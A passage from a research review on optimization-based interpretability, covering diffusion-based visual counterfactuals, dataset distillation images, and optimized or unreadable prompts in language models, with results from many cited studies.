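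On photographs of faces, ACE changed the classifier's decision at least 95% of the time, but on three pairs of ImageNet classes its success rate ranged from 47% to 97%, depending on the classes and the distance. Jeanneret and colleagues also tested two of their explanations on real people. The counterfactuals suggested that frowning pushes the classifier towards "old" and that high cheekbones push it towards "smiling". When one person frowned for a second photograph, the label changed from "young" to "old". The classifier also labelled an unsmiling person with high cheekbones "smiling", and red makeup on the cheeks increased its confidence. Few studies check an explanation against new photographs in this way, though two demonstrations can't show how often such predictions succeed.

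*From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) also avoids a robust helper. The method computes a heatmap of the regions that support the original label and changes only those regions. It uses Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model that works on a compressed version of the image called a latent. In each round, Stable Diffusion redraws the chosen regions, the classifier evaluates the result, and the gradient of the classifier's error is used to adjust the latent inside those regions. On the same three pairs of ImageNet classes as ACE, and with the same type of classifier, a ResNet50, the method changed the decision at least 98.5% of the time. Its images were also closer to real photographs than ACE's for all three pairs, though the difference from ACE's better version was negligible for zebras and sorrel horses.

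### Realistic is not the same as meaningful

Augustin and colleagues tested their 2022 method on 20 researchers in machine learning and related fields. Participants saw each original photograph with three counterfactuals, and marked which counterfactuals had meaningful features of the target class, looked realistic, or showed subtle but understandable changes. The last column gives FID, the distance between the counterfactuals and real photographs of the target classes. Lower is better.

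| Method | Meaningful | Realistic | Subtle | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion, 2022 method | 62.0% | 34.7% | 45.0% | 17.6 |
| Direct search in pixels | 48.4% | 24.6% | 50.6% | 25.6 |
| Blended Diffusion | 38.7% | 52.2% | 31.0% | 27.9 |

Blended Diffusion, an image-editing method adapted for the comparison, produced the most realistic images but the fewest meaningful ones, partly because it sometimes left the photograph almost unchanged. For one picture of a siamang that should have become a gorilla, 80% of participants called the result realistic and 20% meaningful. Automated realism scores also favor nearly unchanged images if they compare counterfactuals with the photographs they came from. The researchers avoided this by using photographs of the target classes for the comparison, while Jeanneret and colleagues used photographs that they had not edited.

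The study used a robust ResNet50 for all three methods, without the cone projection, which the researchers designed for ordinary classifiers. It shows that a diffusion model can improve counterfactuals for a robust classifier, but it doesn't test the method on ordinary ones. Participants also didn't predict what the classifier would do with other images.

### Whose features does the image show?

A feature in a counterfactual can come from the classifier, the robust helper or the generator. *Back to the Feature* (2025), a paper on explaining video classifiers, raises the fundamental concern that the cone projection makes the edits depend on the helper as well as the classifier.

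The angle of the cone gives some idea of how much the helper contributes. On the edge of a 30° cone, the helper supplies sin² 30° = 25% of the direction's squared length. At 15° it supplies only 7%. Augustin and colleagues found that the images often showed no features of the target class at angles of 15° or less, while all their examples showed them at 30° or more. So although the original classifier supplies most of the direction, the helper's smaller share determines whether the photograph stays almost unchanged or becomes readable as the target class.

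But the helper doesn't just impose its own features on the images. The researchers combined three ordinary classifiers with three robust helpers, and changing the helper altered the images about as much as changing the random noise did. Counterfactuals for the robust ResNet-50 itself added text to pictures of "Granny Smith" apples, a quirk it had learned from its training data. This text did not appear when the same network was the helper for a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt. These comparisons were made by eye on a few images, and the three helpers may share features because they had similar robust training.

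The generator's influence depends on what information it has about the target class. Augustin and colleagues used a diffusion model without class labels, so information about the target class had to come from the classifier or the helper. Luu and colleagues removed the helper because it could obscure what the classifier had learned, but they gave Stable Diffusion the name of the target class as a prompt. Stable Diffusion can draw a Persian cat without any classifier, so separating its influence from the classifier's would require running the same edit without the classifier's gradient and seeing what changes. Luu and colleagues' heatmaps show that the classifier responds to the redrawn region, but it would probably respond to any good drawing of a Persian cat.

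Even natural-looking edits can be adversarial. In *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second network, starting from different random weights, to imitate each classifier. If a counterfactual changes the original's decision but not the copy's, it probably depends on a quirk of the original's weights. Among counterfactuals made with the ACE method that changed the original's decision, 98.0% also changed the copy's for a classifier of smiles, but only 80.4% did for blond hair and 29.2% for tumor tissue.

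Bender and colleagues' own method, which searches using the gradients of a smoothed copy of the classifier, scored 92.6%, 97.8% and 100% on the same three tasks. The test somewhat favors this method, because both rely on copies trained to imitate the original classifier. In a simpler task with pictures of squares, removing the diffusion model lowered the method's score from 96.1% to 41.4%. A generator therefore filters out many adversarial changes, but not reliably enough for a natural-looking image to count as evidence that the explanation is faithful.

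Another option is to build the classifier into the generator. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) does this with a layer of human-readable concepts that users can switch on and off. This removes the need for a separate classifier that can handle noisy images, but the explanation then describes the combined model rather than an existing classifier.

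### Comparisons between classifiers

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varies only the classifier's size or accuracy and measures how meaningful its counterfactuals are. A few papers include more than one classifier for other reasons, and their results are mixed.

Luu and colleagues got more realistic images for VGG-16 than for ResNet50 on all three pairs of classes. ResNet50 is more accurate on ImageNet but has only about a fifth as many parameters, so the result would suggest that images become less realistic as accuracy rises but more realistic as size grows. They also took the heatmaps from different kinds of layers in the two networks, which affects where the edits can go.

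Bender and colleagues compared a ResNet-18 with a larger vision transformer on one task, recognizing smiles in photographs to which they had added a small copyright tag. With ACE, 55.9% of the counterfactuals for the ResNet also worked on the copy, compared with 54.6% for the transformer. With their own method, the share fell from 100% for the ResNet to 63.9% for the transformer. Any effect of the classifier therefore depends on the search method, and with only two classifiers, we can't separate the effect of size from that of design.

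In *Counterfactual Image Generation for adversarially robust and interpretable Classifiers*, Bischof, Scheidegger and colleagues (2023) trained a classifier and an image generator together to detect worm damage in apples, trying several networks as the classifier. With their better generator, the generated images' distance from real photographs was 0.073 for a very small ResNet, 0.043 for ResNet18, 0.114 for ResNet50 and 0.021 for a Swin transformer. Realism did not rise or fall steadily with classifier size, and the classifiers changed during training along with the generator.

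None of these comparisons involved asking people what they could learn from the images. Methods now exist for much larger models, such as those in *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026) and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), so a controlled comparison across model sizes should be feasible.

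## Distilled training data: from noise patterns to readable images

Dataset distillation optimizes a few images so that a network learns from them roughly what it would learn from a full dataset. Wang and colleagues compressed the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into ten synthetic images, one per digit. A small network trained on those ten images classified 94% of new digits correctly, compared with 99% after training on the full set. The ten images often looked like random noise.

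Wang and colleagues attribute the noise to the network's starting point. The network always began with the same random weights, so the optimizer could tailor the pixels to those weights, and the images contained information about the weights as well as about digits. The images worked poorly for a network that started from different weights. When the researchers averaged the objective over many random starting points, the images often showed features that distinguish the classes. These images were less efficient, since 100 of them trained a new network to only 80% accuracy.

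The researchers proved a related limit for linear models with squared error. To take such a model from any starting point to the best solution in one training step, a synthetic set needs at least as many examples as the input has dimensions, which would be 784 for digits of 28 × 28 pixels. A much smaller set has to rely on something the starting points have in common.

### Matching gradients and training paths

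The original method computes the gradient for the pixels through every training step, which is slow and unstable for long training runs. Liu and Du (2025), in *The Evolution of Dataset Distillation*, describe the main alternatives. Gradient matching compares what the synthetic images s and the real data D would do to the weights θ at a single step:

minimize distance( ∇ℓ(s; θ), ∇ℓ(D; θ) )

Two datasets that push the weights in the same direction at every step should produce similar networks. In practice small differences add up, so trajectory matching compares longer stretches of training. It takes the weights θ*(t) that a network had at step t of training on real data, trains from there for N steps on the synthetic images, and checks how close the result θ̂ comes to the weights after M steps on real data:

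minimize ‖θ̂(t+N) − θ*(t+M)‖² / ‖θ*(t) − θ*(t+M)‖²

The ratio is 1 if training on the synthetic images leaves the weights unchanged, and 0 if it produces exactly the same weights as training on the real data.

Both objectives refer to the weights of a particular kind of network, and the images tend to suit that kind best. Yin and Shen (2023), in *Dataset Distillation via Curriculum Data Synthesis in Large Data Era*, note that accuracy had declined when researchers trained larger networks on trajectory-matched images. They suspect that matching the weights so closely makes the images too dependent on the network that produced them. Their own method trains a network on the real data, then freezes it and uses it to make and label the images. Larger networks benefited from these images, but this finding is about the size of the network that learns from the images, not the one that makes them.

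### Three architectures in DataDAM

*DataDAM* (Sajedi, Khaki and colleagues, 2023) does vary the network used to make the images, distilling CIFAR-10 with three convolutional networks. Its method matches synthetic images to real ones by where in the image a network responds most strongly, and by their average features in the network's last layer. The simplest network, a ConvNet with three blocks of layers, gave the most natural-looking images. AlexNet and especially VGG-11 gave images that were brighter and had more contrast than photographs.

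The networks were untrained and had random weights, so the difference comes from their design, not from greater ability. It therefore doesn't show that images become less natural as models grow more capable. Sajedi and colleagues suggest that their matching objective affects the pixels more strongly when a network has more layers.

The stranger images also weren't better suited to the network that produced them. VGG-11 reached 56.2% accuracy when trained on its own distilled images and 64.8% when trained on the ConvNet's. If the unnatural brightness had contained information that only VGG-11 could use, VGG-11 should have been more accurate when trained on its own images.

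The researchers also made the images with trained ConvNets, grouped by accuracy. With 50 images per class, the choice of group made little difference. New networks reached 67.0% accuracy when trained on images made with random networks, and 65.3% when trained on images made with the most accurate ones. With one image per class, the figures were 32.0% and 26.9%. The researchers did not compare how these images looked.

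### One image per class for a frozen model

Researchers now often start from a large pre-trained model instead of training a network from scratch. They freeze the model and train only a linear classifier, a single layer that scores each class by a weighted sum of the model's features. Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, adapted gradient matching to this setting. Each step of their method, Linear Gradient Matching, works as follows:

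1. Draw a linear classifier W with random weights.
2. Pass a batch of real images and the synthetic images through the frozen model and W, and compute the classification errors ℓ_real and ℓ_syn.
3. Compute how each error would change W.
4. Adjust the synthetic pixels to reduce the angle between those two changes:

loss = 1 − cos( ∂ℓ_real/∂W, ∂ℓ_syn/∂W )

Only the gradient of the last layer has to match, which makes the method feasible for large models. The researchers ran it for 5,000 steps with three additions meant to stop the images from overfitting the model. They built each image from layers of different resolutions, as in Direct Ascent Synthesis, starting with a single pixel and adding a finer layer every 200 steps. They optimized colors in a form that removes the usual correlations between red, green and blue. They also applied random flips, crops and noise to several copies of every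 image at each step.

The experiments covered four models that had learned without class labels: CLIP, DINOv2, EVA-02 and MoCo-v3. A linear classifier on DINOv2 reached 75% accuracy when trained on one synthetic image for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, compared with 83% when trained on all 1.3 million photographs. Training on one randomly chosen photograph per class gave 50.3%, and training on the photograph closest to each class's average features gave 69.5%.

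### The layers matter mostly to other models

Cazenavette and colleagues removed the additions one at a time to find out what each contributed, using ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes. "Same model" means they trained the classifier on the model that produced the images. "Other models" is the average for the remaining three.

| Version | Same model | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.2% | 77.8% |
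| Without color decorrelation | 86.5% | 76.4% |
| Without layers of different sizes | 85.7% | 67.1% |
| Without random changes | 68.6% | 33.3% |

Without the layers, the images lose coherence and fill up with high-frequency patterns. The source model loses only 1.5 points, but the other models lose 10.7. A classifier can therefore learn almost as much from the noisy images as from the clear ones if it uses the source model. In the metamer experiments too, the inputs that people could recognize were the ones that other networks tended to recognize.

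We can infer almost nothing about whether people can read a distilled image from how useful it is to its source model. Making the images readable did not reduce accuracy in this case, whereas the measures that made MACO's feature visualizations more natural also lowered the activation. The high-frequency patterns were one way of storing the information, but they were not necessary for the model.

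Without the layers, accuracy on other models fell by 18.1 points for images made with CLIP, 10.1 for MoCo-v3, 8.1 for EVA-02 and 6.4 for DINOv2. The two smallest drops were for DINOv2 and EVA-02, the most accurate models on the full dataset. If greater accuracy made a model's gradients noisier, their images should have depended more on the layers.

Cazenavette and colleagues judged the images by eye and measured only how well classifiers trained on them performed. Transfer between models is a plausible sign that an image contains something people can see, but nobody asked participants to name the objects in the images.

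### Which model's images transfer best

DINOv2 was the most accurate of the four models, and the others also learned best from its images. For each model, the last column of the table shows the average accuracy of the other three when they learned from its images. All figures are for the full ImageNet.

| Model used to make the images | All photographs | Own distilled images | Other models, same images |
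|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 83.0% | 75.0% | 59.8% |
| EVA-02 | 81.7% | 70.3% | 57.7% |
| CLIP | 78.7% | 63.0% | 51.9% |
| MoCo-v3 | 76.5% | 63.2% | 55.2% |

Cazenavette and colleagues suggest that a model's quality affects how well its distilled data generalizes. Accuracy doesn't perfectly predict generalization, since MoCo-v3 was the least accurate of the four models but its images transferred better than CLIP's. All four are vision transformers of the same standard size (ViT-B) with different training data and methods, so the comparison can't show any effect of size.

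Similarity between models also affects how well images transfer. The researchers measured how often two models place the same images next to each other, which is the kind of agreement the convergence hypothesis is based on. DINOv2 and EVA-02 agreed most (0.39), and images made with DINOv2 transferred very well to EVA-02. CLIP and MoCo-v3 agreed least (0.18), and images made with either one transferred poorly to the other. A model's images may therefore transfer well partly because the other models in the test happen to resemble it.

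### Dogs that disappear into the background

The most informative images in the paper are some of the least readable. Cazenavette and colleagues distilled Spawrious, a dataset designed to lead classifiers to rely on the background instead of the dog. Its training photographs show bulldogs in forests, corgis in deserts, dachshunds on mountains and Labradors in snow. The test photographs swap the backgrounds, so a classifier that has learned to identify Labradors by the snow fails.

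A linear classifier trained on the full set of training photographs correctly labeled 78% of the test set using DINOv2 but only 36% using MoCo-v3, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The distilled images may explain this gap. Those made with DINOv2 show abstract but mostly recognizable dogs of the right breed. Those made with MoCo-v3 clearly show the forest, desert, mountain and snow, but the dogs are almost indecipherable.

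A person probably could not name the breed in a MoCo-v3 image, yet the image is a good clue to how the classifier will behave. An image can help people predict a model's behavior without being recognizable, much as with the image captioner that reported birds on empty branches. But the missing dog is informative only because the background is legible. If the whole image had been static, a viewer could not have told whether it reflected a shortcut or a failed search.

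The researchers knew the test accuracies when they interpreted the pictures, so the example doesn't show that people could have predicted MoCo-v3's failure from the images alone. CLIP and EVA-02, which fell in between at about 50%, would be a harder test of such predictions.

### Similar accuracy, different pictures

Two papers from 2026 improve on Linear Gradient Matching, and together they show how much the appearance of the images depends on the method. Xia, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Models via Statistical Flow Matching*, worked out what the matched gradient contains. For class c, it is the average over all images of

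(p_c − y_c) · φ(x)

where φ(x) is the list of features that the frozen model computes for image x, y_c is 1 if the image belongs to class c and 0 otherwise, and p_c is the probability that the classifier gives to that class. A classifier with small random weights gives each of C classes a probability of about 1/C. If every class has the same number of images, the gradient becomes approximately

(C − 1)/C² · [ average φ of the other classes − average φ of class c ]

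So the method mostly matches differences between class averages. Features that all classes share cancel out, so the optimization does little to produce them and may exaggerate whatever sets a class apart. This fits both papers' observation that the features of distilled images tend to lie at the edge of their class rather than at its center. A distilled image of a pineapple is therefore better evidence of how a model separates pineapples from other things than of what it treats as a typical pineapple.

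Xia and colleagues checked the approximation by replacing the random classifiers with a fixed one, and then with the formula. Average transfer changed by less than one point for every model. They then computed the class averages once from the whole dataset instead of estimating them from a new batch at each step. This raised average accuracy on ImageNet from 67.9% to 69.3% when each step used only one randomly altered copy of each image. The images also looked clearer than those Linear Gradient Matching made with one copy.

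Their results also qualify two of the earlier findings. With the improved method and ten copies per step, DINOv2's lead in transfer on ImageNet-100 shrank from 2.7 points to 0.8, so the lead may have come more from the method than from the model. Photographs were also a strong baseline again. Training on the photographs closest to each class average in one model gave the other three an average accuracy of 78.5%, slightly better than the 77.8% for images from Linear Gradient Matching. Those synthetic images had beaten photographs on the source model, 87.2% to 80.6%, but their advantage did not transfer to other models. Images from the improved method did beat photographs on other models, with 82.2%.

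Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models*, dispensed with gradient matching. For a frozen model, a formula gives the best linear classifier for any set of images, with a penalty on large weights:

W* = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹Y

X contains the features of the synthetic images, Y contains their labels, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method computes W*, measures its errors on real photographs, and changes the synthetic pixels to reduce those errors.

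Peng and colleagues' method reached 75.6% on ImageNet with DINOv2 and averaged 68.2% across four models, about the same as Linear Gradient Matching with those models. Yet they describe their images as highly textured and unlike natural images, which they consider normal for methods that optimize pixels. Two methods can therefore extract equally useful training data from the same model even though people can read the images from only one of them. This makes illegible distilled images weak evidence that the model has become harder to understand.

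A generative model can also remove the noise. *Generalizing Dataset Distillation via Deep Generative Prior* (2023) optimizes an image generator's inputs instead of the pixels, which reduces high-frequency noise and helps the images work for other architectures. *DIVER* (2026) adds a moderate amount of noise to finished distilled images and uses a generative model to redraw them, aiming to filter out patterns specific to one architecture while keeping the content. Adding too much noise loses that content. As with other generative priors, some of the readable content may come from the generator.

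### Information that no viewer can see

Even a distilled image that looks like noise can have a specific meaning in how it affects a network. In *What is Dataset Distillation Learning?*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied images that four older methods had made from CIFAR-10. Interpreting an image required calculation as well as looking, so they used influence functions, which estimate how much a training example affects a network's predictions for other images. One distilled image mainly helped networks recognize yellow cars, and another helped with cars in parking lots.

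Networks trained on ordinary photographs could classify many of the distilled images correctly. For two of the distillation methods, including trajectory matching, such a network classified all the distilled images correctly halfway through its training. Its accuracy on new photographs kept rising after that, which suggests that the distilled images contain mostly what a network learns early. The predictions of networks trained on distilled images were also closer to those of a network whose training was stopped early than to those of a network trained on a small sample of photographs. As explanations, these images would therefore leave out much of what a fully trained network has learned.

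Some of the information in distilled images can't appear on a screen. Pixel values in a photograph run from 0 to 1, but the optimizer can set values outside that range. When Yang and colleagues clipped one method's images to the normal range, the accuracy of networks trained on them fell from 58% to 44%, so the networks had been using data that a displayed copy leaves out.

Distilled images can also reveal how they were made. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Black Box into White Box*, trained networks on distilled datasets and recorded how the error fell during training. A second model could predict from these error curves which architecture and distillation method had produced the images. An attacker who knows the architecture can train a close copy of the original network, then use it to infer whether a particular photograph was in the original dataset. Many people had assumed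 that distilled data protects privacy because the images look so unlike the originals.

People can also add hidden information deliberately. *From Compression to Accountability* (2026) describes a way to protect the copyright of distilled datasets by making invisible changes to the images.

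## Optimized prompts in language models

Text can't change by tiny amounts the way pixels and sound waves can, because a language model processes it as tokens, and there is nothing halfway between the token for "cat" and the token for "dog". Gradient ascent therefore doesn't work directly on text. Inside the model, though, each token becomes a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which can change gradually. So researchers either optimize the vectors and look up the nearest words afterward, or keep to real tokens and use the gradient only to suggest swaps. Optimizing vectors is easier, but researchers then have to translate the result into text. Swapping tokens avoids that step, though the search often gets stuck.

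### Prompts that read as something else

Khashabi and colleagues tested how badly the translation can go wrong. They trained continuous prompts for a frozen GPT-2 on five classification tasks, such as judging whether a movie review is positive. As the nearest word to each vector, they took the token whose own vector had the highest dot product with it. They then tried to make the reading misleading by adding a second term to the training objective:

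ℓ(p) + γ · ‖p − e(t)‖² / L

ℓ(p) is the model's error on the task with prompt p, e(t) contains the token vectors of a chosen text t, and L is the length of the prompt in tokens. The second term pulls the prompt toward the chosen text. The researchers used 62 texts that had nothing to do with the tasks, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from a large text collection. Each search started at the chosen text's own vectors.

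| Task | Accuracy, free prompt | Accuracy, prompt tied to unrelated text | Word overlap with that text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, two grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| Movie reviews, five grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

One prompt sorted movie reviews into five grades as well as usual, even though its nearest words formed a line of computer code. The researchers also kept some prompts close to correct descriptions of their tasks. These prompts lost about 1.5% of their accuracy on average, roughly as much as prompts kept close to irrelevant text. The nearest words therefore gave no useful information about what a prompt did.

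Khashabi and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that many vectors map to the same word. Suppose vectors had two numbers and the vocabulary had two words, "good" at (1, 0) and "bad" at (0, 1). Every vector whose first number is larger would map to "good", including (1, 0.9) and (50, 3), so the optimizer could change the vector a lot without changing the word. The second is that a continuous prompt enters before the first layer, and the more layers follow, the more a small change to the prompt can alter what the model computes.

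If depth matters, larger models should be easier to mislead in this way. The researchers compared four sizes of GPT-2 on the two-grade review task. Tying the prompt to unrelated sentences reduced accuracy by 1.2% in the smallest model (124 million parameters), 0.5% to 0.7% in the two middle sizes, and 0.2% in the largest (1.5 billion).

This is one of the few comparisons within a single design where scale makes an explanation less trustworthy, but it doesn't support a broad conclusion. The change is only about one percentage point on one task, in models small and old by current standards. The larger versions of GPT-2 are also wider, so a prompt of the same length contains more numbers to adjust. Most importantly, the researchers searched for misleading prompts on purpose. Their result means that such prompts reduce accuracy less in larger models, not that ordinary optimization tends to produce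 them. Ordinary continuous prompts also tend to read as seemingly irrelevant words, but the size comparison didn't measure whether this gets worse in larger models.

Deliberately misleading prompts could still cause harm. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a continuous prompt for ranking résumés. The words nearest to the prompt might describe the task in harmless terms while the prompt discriminates against a minority group, so customers who checked the words would be falsely reassured.

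### Using the model to read the vectors

Looking up the words nearest to each vector ignores what the model does with the vectors together. *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts* (Ramati, Gottesman and Geva, 2024) introduces InSPEcT, a method that uses the model's own processing instead. InSPEcT runs the model on a continuous prompt, records the activations at one layer, and inserts them into a second run of the same model. The text in the second run lists descriptions of several other tasks and leaves a gap for one more, which the model fills in. For a prompt trained on movie reviews, Llama 2 7B wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative".

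The researchers trained 12 prompts per task, saved copies of them during training, and compared the generated descriptions with correct ones. The descriptions became more accurate as the prompts became more effective, and longer prompts gave better descriptions. Llama 3 8B showed similar trends. This is evidence against the idea that effective continuous prompts have no readable content. Some of the trend may reflect the early copies, which had learned little that anyone could describe. The comparison also doesn't vary model size.

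InSPEcT could also help people predict mistakes. Ramati and colleagues trained prompts on a dataset of sentence pairs in which certain words happen to go with certain answers. When a description generated by InSPEcT contained one of these words, the model tended to give the associated answer too often for examples with that word. It showed no such bias, on average, for words missing from the description.

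Khashabi and colleagues designed their prompts to defeat nearest-word lookup, so the prompts might not mislead a method based on the model's activations. But InSPEcT has its own prior, because a language model writes fluent text whatever vectors it receives, and the examples in the second run make it more likely to describe a classification task.

### Searching for text that activates a unit

To stay with real tokens, many researchers use a method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient, or a variant of it:

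1. Start with any sequence of tokens and compute the gradient g of the objective for the vector at each position.
2. Estimate the gain from replacing the current token u with another token v as g · (e_v − e_u), where e_u and e_v are the two tokens' vectors.
3. Choose some of the most promising swaps at random, run the model on each resulting text, and keep the best one.
4. Repeat.

The estimate in step 2 assumes the objective changes linearly between two tokens. Since tokens can be far apart, the estimate is often wrong, so step 3 has to check each candidate with the model.

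Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024), in *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, adapted this search to feature visualization in Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters. Maximizing activation alone tends to produce gibberish, so their method, Evolutionary Prompt Optimization, adds a prior:

score = a(t) − λ · s(t)

Here a(t) is the activation that text t produces, and s(t) is the text's average surprise, which is the average negative log probability that a language model gives each token based on the tokens before it. The best λ differs from unit to unit, so the method keeps eight texts at once, each for a different λ between 0.1 and 10, and returns results ranging from fluent to garbled.

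In one test, the researchers looked for texts that made the model predict "dog" as the next token without using the word. A fairly readable result was "canine not running is shown by 1. >The". A much less readable text raised the score for "dog" only modestly, from 3.24 to 4.62, while its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is, was about 90 times as high.

The clearest example was a neuron in layer 10 that responds strongly to phrases such as "for example" and "i.e.". The search also found that it responds to the Spanish word "ejemplo" and the misspelling "exmaple", and that it responds strongly to combinations such as "ie for example". Such combinations are rare in real text, but the strong response to them suggests that the neuron adds up several cues. At one level of fluency, the optimized texts produced activations 1 to 1.5 units higher than the best examples from 500 million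 tokens of real text.

These texts show only what activates the neuron most strongly. At activations below 5, it also responded to many things unrelated to examples. A neuron in layer 3 was hard to interpret even at its highest activations, where it responded to words for components, numbered lists and the word "depending". Thompson and colleagues warn that the most activating prompts can mislead people about what a unit typically does. The matching task with harder photographs showed a similar problem in vision models.

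The search was also unreliable. In 60 runs for the layer 10 neuron, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2 depending on the random start. A single run may produce unreadable text only because the search got stuck.

More capable models can also help by measuring the fluency of the optimized text. The model that does this can be different from the one under study, as long as both divide text into the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues found that people understood the texts more easily when a larger model measured fluency. As with generative priors for images, this improvement comes from the prior, so it doesn't show whether the model under study has become easier to interpret.

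### Stronger activation, clearer text

Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, asked whether text needs a fluency prior. They optimized text for sparse autoencoder features, rather than single neurons, in Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion parameters. Their method, ADAPT, first builds texts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability. It then mixes gradient-guided swaps with swaps generated by the model, and increases a fluency penalty during the search. On 486 features from six layers, ADAPT got a higher activation than the plain token-swap search 70.4% of the time.

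Three raters, one of them an author, then judged texts for 60 features on a scale from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (an obvious pattern that matches real examples). For the plain search, which had no fluency penalty, texts with stronger activations were easier to interpret (correlation 0.645). Most texts that activated a feature more strongly than the best real example were interpretable. Adding a moderate fluency penalty to the plain search made little difference to the ratings, and stronger penalties made it harder to reach high activations. The raters gave ADAPT's texts the highest scores.

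By contrast, images optimized without a prior can produce a very high activation and still look like pure static. The difference may arise because an optimizer can change every pixel slightly but can only swap whole tokens, which makes the vocabulary a weak prior. Sparse autoencoders also aim to give each feature a single meaning, so the result for prompts may not hold for neurons with several meanings.

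The correlation has some weaknesses as evidence. Fifty of the features came from a sample weighted toward difficult ones in the last three layers, and the researchers added ten more because a search had beaten the best real example. Deliberately including extreme cases can raise a correlation. The raters also saw an explanation of each feature and its strongest real examples, so they were checking for a known pattern rather than discovering one. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show where language models fall on Olah's curve.

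The paper's tests of the search method are also relevant to other studies. The plain search uses the gradient to rank possible swaps, but the swaps that improved the activation were spread almost evenly across the ranking, though the largest gains were more common near the top. When Cardoso and colleagues repeated a search from the same starting text, the final activations typically differed by about 20% of the best real example's activation. So when the optimized input is text, gibberish is often a sign that the search was unfinished.

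### Unreadable prompts that work

An optimized prompt can also replace an ordinary instruction. Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023), in *Prompts have evil twins*, took an instruction p*, collected 100 responses to it from the model Vicuna-7B, and searched for another prompt p that made the same responses likely. They measured the remaining difference as

average over responses d of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

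A value of zero means the two prompts work equally well on these responses. For "Describe the star formation process", the search found a garbled string ending in "cation of stars efect", with a difference of 4.4. GPT-4, which had seen only the responses, suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?", with a difference of 16.3.

Across 100 instructions, the optimized prompt matched the instruction more closely than GPT-4's suggestion 92% of the time when the search started from that suggestion, but only 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Most of the advantage therefore came from refining a readable prompt, not from gibberish working better. Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse, while removing tokens uncommon in English had no significant effect.

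These prompts are also less opaque than they look. *Evil twins are not that evil* (Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues, 2024) examines similar prompts in six models with 1 billion to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt had ten tokens and made the model produce an exact continuation. In Pythia-6.9B, the researchers could delete at least one token from 73% of the prompts without changing the output. The last token mattered most and usually led naturally into the continuation. The researchers could replace some of the other tokens with many unrelated ones and get the same result, but they could replace a few only with related words, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".

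People can predict the effect of some edits. In one garbled prompt, changing "Phoenix" to "Toronto" changed the output from "the largest city in Arizona" to "the largest city in Canada". The researchers also marked the tokens they thought mattered, and these had a median of 2 working substitutes, compared with 15 for the rest. The researchers had read the continuations beforehand, which made the task easier.

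Rakotonirina and colleagues found that natural prompts also contain filler. They could remove 61% of the tokens, on average, and still get the same continuation. Some of the apparent noise in an optimized prompt is therefore filler that doesn't affect the continuation and is there only because the search had to fill ten token positions.

The amount of filler does not consistently rise or fall with model size. The share of prompts that the researchers could shorten rose from 60% in Pythia-1.4B to 86% in Pythia-12B, but it was 60% in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. It was 27% in a version of OLMo-7B trained to follow instructions. The samples for the larger models were small, with 129 prompts for Pythia-12B.

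Even if two prompts lead to the same output, the model may process them differently. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) studied 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters. They also studied a small model that they trained on children's stories, using whole words as tokens. For the small model, one optimized prompt equivalent to "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass" began "Bee Squeak Dickie paw". In the two models whose training data they could examine, optimized prompts used rarer tokens than natural prompts did.

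Simple classifiers could distinguish optimized prompts from natural ones using a few of the model's internal activations. In models trained to follow instructions, the internal predictions for the two kinds of prompt were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged again near the end. An optimized prompt may therefore be poor evidence of how a model arrives at its answer to a natural one. However, switching off the most distinctive activations generally impaired optimized prompts no more than natural ones, and the researchers found no sign that unreadable prompts depend on a separate mechanism.

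### Do larger models respond to them too?

A gradient-guided search needs a model's weights, which companies don't release for closed models. Evidence about closed models therefore comes from prompts optimized on smaller, open ones. This evidence can show whether a capable model responds to an unreadable prompt, but not whether optimizing a prompt on that model would make the prompt unreadable.

In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed and colleagues gave 100 prompts optimized on Vicuna-7B to other models and used GPT-4 to judge whether the responses faithfully answered the original instructions. Responses got the top rating for 71 prompts on Vicuna-7B, 64 on Vicuna-13B, 75 on Gemini Pro, 62 on GPT-4 and 36 on Claude 3 Haiku. The prompts often worked on other models, but their success didn't rise or fall steadily with capability.

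The Pythia models allow a cleaner comparison because they were trained on the same data in the same order. Prompts optimized on larger models worked well on smaller ones, but prompts optimized on smaller models worked less well on larger ones. If larger models relied more on patterns that smaller models don't share, the opposite result would be more likely. However, the measure of transfer divides the mismatch on the new model by the mismatch on the original one, so prompts from a large model can appear to transfer well just because the search on that model did poorly.

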